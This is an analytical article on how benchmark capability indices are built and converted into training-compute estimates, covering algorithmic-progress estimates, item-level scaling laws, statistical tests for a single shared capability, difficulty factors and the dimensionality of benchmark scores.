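
In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Their 90% intervals are each about 6 points wide and overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Extending the faster trend to early December gives a best score of 169, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175.

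The actual record is now higher than the central forecast but inside that interval. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page about that model, lists a best score of 173 and gives GPT-5.2 a score of 155, compared with 153.3 in the September data. The model had not changed, but Epoch refits the whole index as new results and benchmarks come in, which can move old scores by a point or two. Comparisons should therefore use figures from the same version of the index.

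The fit uses only benchmark scores. Epoch makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute, release date or developer. A wrong FLOP figure therefore can't distort the index, so an analyst can compare the index with compute without circularity. But estimating compute from the index requires another step, with new assumptions.

### From capability to compute

The Rosetta Stone paper takes this step to measure algorithmic progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. It fits an early version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On its scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. It then assumes

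M = k ln C + b

where C is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute and b is the quality of the training recipe.

To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, whose average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model with known compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, excluding distilled ones (smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs), b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

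The result depends heavily on the choice of family:

| Reference family | k | Annual rise in b | Annual fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

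Individual conversions are also sensitive to the value of k, because the formula divides by k inside an exponential. GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, which corresponds to 16 times as much effective compute with the Llama 2 value of k and more than 100 times as much with the Llama 3.1 value. GPT-5 very likely used less raw compute than GPT-4.5.

Small biases in capability also become noticeable when converted to compute. The researchers compared indices built from benchmarks that leading developers report with indices built from benchmarks that those developers don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the indices built from reported benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant, but with the average k it would correspond to a factor of two in compute, about the same as the apparent gain from test preparation on MMLU.

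The paper's other methods gave a wide range of estimates. Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of within families, gave a fall of 2.7-fold a year at the capability frontier. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, and the fit attributes some of the effect of better recipes to compute. A regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold. Looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

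That last method can give very wrong results over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold reduction as a monthly rate would mean that compute efficiency improves more than 200 million-fold a year.

### Missing information about the leading models

Estimating b for a model requires its training compute, which leading developers rarely disclose. Using one of Epoch's imputed values would be circular, since those are derived from benchmark scores. The researchers also had to decide which models were distilled, often without confirmation from the developer. Even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it was released, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the distilled models lowered the central estimate only slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold a year, but that comparison doesn't test whether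 the compute figures are accurate.

The lack of data also hides any changes in k, which would make the saving from a better recipe depend on scale. Testing for such changes would require strong models trained with very different amounts of compute, and the researchers had too few of them.

In the September data for the current index, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points in the LLaMA and Llama 2 families but 8 in the Llama 3.1 family. (These slopes are based on the 6ND formula, with 15 trillion tokens for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models.) Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 corresponds to about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the Llama 2 line and 4 × 10²⁹ on the Llama 3.1 line, a 50-fold difference. Both estimates exceed the largest known training run, Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

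Both results are implausibly high as estimates of the compute Anthropic used. They are not absurd as estimates of effective compute, because methods improved for two years between the Llama 3.1 models and Claude Fable 5. But both lines are extrapolated to thousands of times the compute of the largest model in their family, and more benchmark data would not show whether they stay straight that far. Combining benchmarks makes the capability score more reliable, but it doesn't make converting that score to compute any easier.

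### Modelling individual questions

The index treats each benchmark as one unit, so its results depend on how test designers group their questions. If someone split MMLU into two halves and entered both, MMLU would count about twice as much, even though the answers would be the same. The Rosetta Stone paper uses total scores despite this because many benchmarks have no other published results, and it suggests that future work use results for individual questions.

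Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, do this and also include compute in the model. They give each question j a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model's ability θ depends on its training compute C, and its expected benchmark score is the average over all N questions:

θ = a log C + b

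A = (1/N) Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−dⱼ(θ − zⱼ)))

The benchmark's S-curve then follows from its questions instead of being assumed. A test whose questions are about equally hard has a steep curve and a narrow useful range. If the difficulties are spread out, the curve is shallower and useful over more orders of magnitude. To estimate compute, an analyst would find the θ that gives the observed score and solve the first equation for C.

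Truong and colleagues tested the approach on 6,612 checkpoints of small models, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of data. The models had answered 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They used the models trained on five of the mixtures to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. For models trained on the other 20, they used only 50 questions per benchmark. An algorithm picked each question so that its difficulty matched the model's estimated ability.

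They also replaced right-or-wrong answers with the probability that a model gives to the correct option. This probability shows how close the model came, whereas a wrong answer is scored the same whether the model gave the correct option a probability of 2% or 45%. In simulations of the simplest version, data from two models were enough to estimate question difficulty accurately, compared with at least 64 models when using right-or-wrong answers.

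The main test was whether scaling curves fitted to smaller models could predict which of two data mixtures was better for a 1-billion-parameter model. Compared with the usual two-step fit, the question-level method did about as well on MMLU and the two ARC benchmarks, and better on four others, including OpenBookQA and PIQA. It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which Truong and colleagues attribute to questions that are too similar. Choosing among BoolQ's questions gains almost nothing because their difficulty varies little (a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge) and they separate strong and weak models poorly.

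Because ability and difficulty are separate, results can carry over from one set of questions to another. Abilities estimated on ARC Easy alone accurately predicted how scores on ARC Challenge would rise with compute. This could help with contaminated benchmarks, because an analyst who knows each question's difficulty can estimate ability from only the uncontaminated questions, without a new reference curve. Those questions would still have to measure the same skill, and their difficulty estimates would have to come from models that had not memorised the questions.

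The method also needs data that outsiders rarely have, because developers of closed models seldom release their models' answers to individual questions, let alone the probabilities behind them. Question difficulties estimated with one prompt or question format may not hold for another. The parameters a and b also have to be fitted separately for each data mixture, so an unknown training recipe causes the same problem as it does for a single benchmark curve.

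## When tasks imply different amounts of compute

Different tasks often imply different amounts of compute for the same model. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the Llama-2-equivalent estimates differed by a factor of 15 depending on the target task. Such a gap may mean the model is better at some things than its overall level suggests. But noise and the shape of the curves alone can also produce one, even when a single capability drives every score.

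### One capability, three answers

Suppose that one capability, which depends only on compute, determines how well models do on three tests that differ only in difficulty. Each test has 200 four-option questions and the same curve as the worked example for GPQA Diamond, with a floor of 0.25, a ceiling of 0.95 and a steepness of 0.686. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores about one standard error above its expected score on the easy test, exactly as expected on the middle one, and about one standard error below its expected score on the hard one.

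| Test | Midpoint (log₁₀ FLOP) | Expected score | Actual score | Implied compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21.5 | 89.2% | 91.5% (183 correct) | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Middle | 25 | 60.0% | 60.0% (120 correct) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Hard | 28.5 | 30.8% | 27.5% (55 correct) | 5.0 × 10²³ |

The easy test implies 125 times as much compute as the hard one, although luck added only five correct answers on the easy test and removed only seven on the hard one. If the model took fresh versions of both tests many times, the two estimates would differ by a factor of at least 100 about one time in seven, counting the times when a score falls outside the curve's limits.

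### Testing for a shared value

The useful question is whether a single compute value could plausibly have produced all three scores. To answer it, an analyst can compare two explanations. In one, all the tests share a compute value x. In the other, each test j has its own value xⱼ. Let Lⱼ(x) be the probability of the observed number of correct answers on test j if the model's compute is x. The test statistic is

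T = 2 [Σ ln Lⱼ(x̂ⱼ) − Σ ln Lⱼ(x̂)]

where x̂ⱼ is the value that best fits test j alone and x̂ is the shared value that best fits them all. Separate values always fit at least as well, so T is never negative. If one shared value is correct, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of tests.

In the example, the best shared value is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which predicts about 179, 121 and 62 correct answers. T is 2.2, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large 33% of the time, so the scores are consistent with a single capability. Together they also estimate the model's compute to within a factor of about three, with most of that precision coming from the middle test.

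Now suppose chance shifts the scores the other way, and the model gets 170 easy, 120 middle and 75 hard questions right. The easy test implies 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hard one 1.9 × 10²⁶, a 146-fold gap. That is close to the earlier gap, but T is now 7.3 and the p-value is 0.026. The evidence against a shared value is much stronger because these scores lie further from their expected values. The gap in compute is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the tests disagree.

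Symmetric error bars on the compute estimates can hide a real conflict between tasks or exaggerate a weak one. For the hard test score of 27.5%, the straight-line error formula gives a 95% bar reaching up to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Putting the score's interval through the inverse curve gives an upper limit of only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no lower limit. The symmetric bar is too long toward the middle of the curve and too short toward the floor. With 170 easy and 75 hard questions correct, symmetric errors give a gap this large a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the likelihood test on the same two scores gives about 1 in 120.

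Working with scores also lets the analyst keep all of them. A hard-test score of 24% has no implied compute, but its probability is still easy to calculate for any compute value. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable so close to a limit, so the analyst should simulate the distribution of T instead.

These calculations treat the reference curves as exact. A simple way to include their uncertainty is to find the x that minimises

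Q = Σ (observed scoreⱼ − Aⱼ(x))² / (SE of scoreⱼ² + SE of curveⱼ²)

and compare the minimum with the same chi-squared distribution. If each curve could independently be off by 3 percentage points, the p-value in the second example rises from 0.026 to about 0.17. Errors that the curves share need different treatment. If all the calibration models' compute figures are too high by the same factor, for instance, the resulting compute estimate is wrong, but the tests still agree with one another.

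### Noise and weak correlations

With scores from many models, researchers usually look at correlations between tests instead. Low correlations seem to suggest separate abilities, but random error lowers them too. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904 and gave a formula for it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variance in each test's scores that does not come from random error. Reliability depends on the models as well as the test, because random error makes up more of the variance when the models are close in ability.

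Suppose models spread evenly between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP take the easy and hard tests from the example. The reliabilities are 0.495 and 0.309, and the expected correlation between the tests is 0.374. Dividing by √(0.495 × 0.309) = 0.391 gives a true correlation of 0.96. Even without noise, the correlation is below 1 because the two curves bend in opposite directions over this range.

This effect makes it hard to interpret a drop in correlations among the newest models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis to scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of reasoning models. That may be correct, but the later group has only four models, too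 few for a firm conclusion, and most of the tests were close to saturation by then, so low reliability could account for at least part of the change.

### Difficulty factors

A second component can appear even when there is no noise and only one capability. Psychologists met this problem in the 1940s. Guilford found a factor related to question difficulty in a test of musical pitch. This factor need not mean that people use different abilities to hear large and small differences in pitch. Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, pointed out that the more two tests differ in difficulty, the lower their maximum possible correlation, and that factor analysis represents these differences as additional factors. Carroll (1945), in *The Effect of Difficulty and Chance Success on Correlations between Items*, warned that the ordinary correlation coefficient tends to fall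 as tests become less similar in difficulty, and also studied the effect of lucky guesses. *The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* derived the covariance between tests mathematically and reached a similar conclusion about a spurious factor.

*Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (McDonald, 1967) attributes the effect to curvature. Factor analysis assumes that each score is a straight-line function of the underlying factors. If the scores are instead curved functions of one ability, the first factor captures only the straight-line part. The curves for easy and hard tests bend in different directions, so the leftover curvature is correlated across tests and forms another factor.

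The table shows this for five models on the three tests, with no random error at all:

| Test | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | Weight in first component | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54% | 77% | 89% | 93% | 95% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 29% | 39% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Hard | 25% | 27% | 31% | 43% | 66% | 0.56 | −0.71 |

Compute determines every number in the table. The first component explains 88% of the variance and the second 11%. Someone who saw only the weights might mistakenly conclude that the second component separates "basic skills" from "advanced reasoning".

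Two signs help identify a difficulty factor. The weights follow the tests' average scores, as they do here, and the models' positions on the component form an arch when plotted against capability. In the example, the positions rise from −0.68 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.71 at 10²⁵, then fall back to −0.68 at 10²⁹. McDonald checked for both signs in data from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. One factor's weights followed the average scores, and it corresponded to the squared term in a curved model with one ability. McDonald also warned that some difficulty factors may be genuine, since easy and hard tasks can differ in kind.

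Krakauer's data may contain an example. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explains 90% of the variance and the second about 7%. The weights on the second component are 0.62 for GSM8K, 0.34 for HumanEval, 0.04 for MMLU, −0.43 for MATH and −0.56 for GPQA Diamond. Krakauer interprets this as a contrast between execution and reasoning. But the weights also fall roughly as the benchmarks get harder for these models, which is the pattern a difficulty factor would produce. The weights alone aren't enough to choose between the two explanations.

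### Wrong ceilings

Rescaling each score between its floor and ceiling and taking the logit removes the curvature. In the example, all three logits are straight-line functions of log compute, and the second component disappears. This only works if the floors and ceilings are right.

If an analyst assumes a ceiling of 100% instead of 95% for every test and leaves the rest of the curves unchanged, the easy test implies 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model trained with 10²⁵, and the hard test implies 7.8 × 10²⁴, even if the model scores exactly as expected. For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap between the two estimates grows to a factor of about 90. Unlike a gap caused by noise, this one would reappear whenever someone repeated the tests, and longer tests would make it look more certain.

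Fitted ceilings can be badly wrong. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and obtained ceilings of 94% for MMLU, from seven points, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, from eight. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval was 104%, which no model can reach. An analyst should check whether a repeated disagreement between tasks survives reasonable changes to the ceilings before treating it as a sign of separate abilities.

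### Reversals and state-trace analysis

Some patterns are hard to explain with a single quantity, whatever the shape of the curves. The most obvious is a reversal of order, where model A clearly beats model B on one test and B clearly beats A on another. If both scores rise with the same capability, A must have more of it than B to explain the first result and less to explain the second.

State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, turns this idea into a general method. The analyst plots each model's score on one test against its score on another, leaving compute out. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, give the proof behind it. Let θ be the capability and let the two scores be

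A₁ = g₁(θ) and A₂ = g₂(θ)

where both functions always increase. Then θ = g₁⁻¹(A₁), so

A₂ = g₂(g₁⁻¹(A₁))

An increasing function of an increasing function is increasing, so all the models must lie on one rising curve, apart from noise. The proof works for any S-curve, so a wrong ceiling or steepness can't affect the result.

Points that fall on two separate curves, or fill a whole region, suggest that at least one more quantity varies. A single curve that rises and then falls is ambiguous, because Ashby and Bamber show that one quantity can produce it if performance on one of the tests gets worse as the quantity increases. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* likewise explains that a failed test for a single underlying variable means either that there are several or that the assumption that scores always rise was wrong. TruthfulQA would be a bad choice because its scores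 fall as compute rises in some model families.

A convincing reversal requires a lot of data. At scores around 60% on 200 questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of 4.9 points if their errors are independent. A lead must therefore be nearly 10 points to be significant at the 5% level, and a reversal needs one such lead in each direction. With 1,000 questions, leads of about 4 points are enough. Near the ceiling or floor, true differences are often too small to detect even on long tests, so mid-range scores give the best evidence.

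Searching for reversals also turns up false ones. Sixty models form 1,770 pairs, and a few will probably show striking reversals by luck. Anyone who finds a pair this way should retest both models on fresh questions. Even if the reversal holds up, the second quantity may be shallow. In Apple's experiments with benchmark-targeted training data, a model could lead another trained with the same compute on the ten targeted benchmarks and trail it on 39 others. That rules out a single quantity behind all the scores, but familiarity with the targeted tests could account for some of the difference.

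### Straight lines between logits

If the analyst is willing to assume logistic curves from 0 to 1, one capability makes a more specific prediction than a rising curve. Let p₁ and p₂ be the expected scores on two tests, with steepnesses k₁ and k₂ and midpoints x₁ and x₂:

logit(p₁) = k₁(x − x₁)

logit(p₂) = k₂(x − x₂)

The first equation gives x = x₁ + logit(p₁)/k₁. Putting this into the second gives

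logit(p₂) = (k₂/k₁) logit(p₁) + k₂(x₁ − x₂)

Plotting one test's logit against the other's therefore puts the models on a straight line, with a slope equal to the ratio of the tests' steepnesses. This doesn't require knowing any model's compute. Tests with a guessing floor or a lower ceiling also give a straight line after rescaling.

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues used this relationship to look for contamination in AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. They compared scores on it with scores on MATH-500, which is older than all the models in the comparison. Leaked AIME 2025 problems could have helped only models released after the competition, so they fitted

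logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β logit(MATH-500 score) + γN + ε

where N is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. A positive γ would mean that the newer models lie on a higher parallel line, with better AIME scores than their MATH-500 scores predict. Using 90 models from the range of MATH-500 scores in which the two groups overlap, they found a positive shift that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They concluded that there was no clear sign of inflated scores, but that modest contamination remained possible.

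The result is also evidence that one quantity can account for both tests, but it is weak because the regression assumes a straight line and only checks for a shift between two groups. A curve-fitting error could also produce a shift. If mistakes in the answer key limited MATH-500 scores to 98%, models scoring 90% and 97% would be 2.2 logits apart, but the regression would put them 1.3 apart. The strongest models, most of which are new, would then seem to do surprisingly well on AIME. Restricting the comparison to overlapping scores reduces this problem.

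### How many dimensions real scores have

Real models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance.

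That study chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same shape. Other rules and datasets give different numbers, so a count of factors means little without the rule that produced it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier study that found three factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The factors were moderately correlated, and comprehension was closely related to model size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that the three-factor study covered 29 models and 27 tasks, and that another study, with 60 models and 44 benchmarks, reported eight factors.

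The best-known candidate for a second dimension comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variance, and its largest weights are all positive. The second is only "borderline significant" in a parallel analysis. It has positive weights for tests of agents, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights for two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scores lowest.

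VideoMME, a test of video understanding, and the top tier of FrontierMath both have negative weights despite differing greatly in difficulty, so this does not look like a difficulty factor. The pattern also fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. However, many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models. For Claude models, these would often have included other Claude models, which could have made the family pattern look stronger than it was. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes a single number for each model, says rankings are likely to reverse between areas such as coding and multimodal understanding, but finds that the single number still predicts benchmark scores well.

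We can also look for extra dimensions by checking whether they improve predictions. Zhu did this with data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Of 421 model configurations, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which measured economically useful work. The first component explained 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted better than one, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Three factors also predicted better than one on the eight other benchmarks.

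That advantage appeared with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Curvature could explain the difference, because a linear method needs extra factors to represent a curved relationship with one capability, while a decision tree can approximate the curve from a single factor. But the linear methods also gave the most accurate predictions overall, and 96 configurations, some of them different settings of the same model, is a small sample for fitting trees. The result is therefore consistent with either several real dimensions or a single dimension with curved relationships.

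The dimensions that depend on compute matter most for estimating it. In Hanlin Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard data, the top three components explain about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rises with pretraining compute, while the upper boundaries of the other two are almost flat. This suggests that more compute mainly moves models along one dimension, and that training choices spread them out along others.

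This result is partly built into the method, because principal components are uncorrelated with one another. If the first closely follows log compute, the others can have little linear relationship with it. They could still form an arch when plotted against it, as a difficulty factor would. The flat upper boundaries are some evidence against an arch, but they show only one edge of the data.

If a single quantity determined scores on both MATH Level 5, a mathematics test, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, through a logistic curve for each, anything that raised it would move the two logits in the same ratio. In the fit by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose over time by 6.2 logits on MATH Level 5 and 1.8 logits on MMLU-Pro, a ratio of 3.4. Increasing model size late in the period moved the logits in a ratio of only 1.6. Allowing for a 10% guessing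 floor on MMLU-Pro brings the ratios closer, to about 2.3 and 1.5. Newer methods seem to have helped mathematics more than a single quantity would allow. The comparison is rough, because some of the scores are close to a limit and the best models on one test need not be the best on the other.

Averages over many models show a smaller imbalance. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was worth 7.5 times as much compute on MMLU-Pro and 11 times as much on MATH Level 5. If better methods simply multiplied effective compute, the two figures would be equal. They differ by a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with the spread in efficiency between individual models on either test. That spread was wider in mathematics, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematical ability.

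Together, these studies suggest that benchmark scores vary along one dominant dimension and some smaller but real ones, which reflect what developers chose to work on. A compute estimate from a mixed set of tests captures most of the dominant dimension, while an estimate from mathematics alone also reflects how much a developer worked on mathematics.

### When agreement proves little

Tests can also agree without measuring the same capability. One reason is that the comparison may be too weak to detect a difference. Suppose the three tests in the example measure separate skills, and the model's skills correspond to 10²⁶ FLOP on the easy test, 10²⁵ on the middle one and 10²⁴ on the hard one. Despite this hundredfold difference, the likelihood test would reject a single compute value at the 5% level only about a quarter of the time.

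Progress over time can make unrelated skills look like a single skill. In a hypothetical set of four yearly generations of models, scores on two tests are uncorrelated within each generation, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the average on both tests rises by 15 points a year, the correlation across all the models is 0.92. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

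Adjusting for release date or model size lowers the agreement between benchmarks but doesn't eliminate it. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, the main one explained 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and adjusting for date lowered this by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu reports that Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size on another leaderboard, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. These adjustments can remove too much, because newer and larger models really are more capable.

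Even a perfect rising curve in a state-trace plot would not show how many abilities models have. Ashby and Bamber stress that the method counts the quantities that vary in the data, not the systems that produce the scores. If every developer improves coding and mathematics at the same pace, the two will look like one capability. Benchmark scores look much the same in what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, where one ability improves everything, and a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately and customers want all of them.

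The difference would matter if a developer changed its priorities. In a deep world, a model trained mainly for coding would also improve at mathematics, and a curve fitted to past models would still give similar compute estimates for both. In a contingent world, the two estimates would differ. Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general trend. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.
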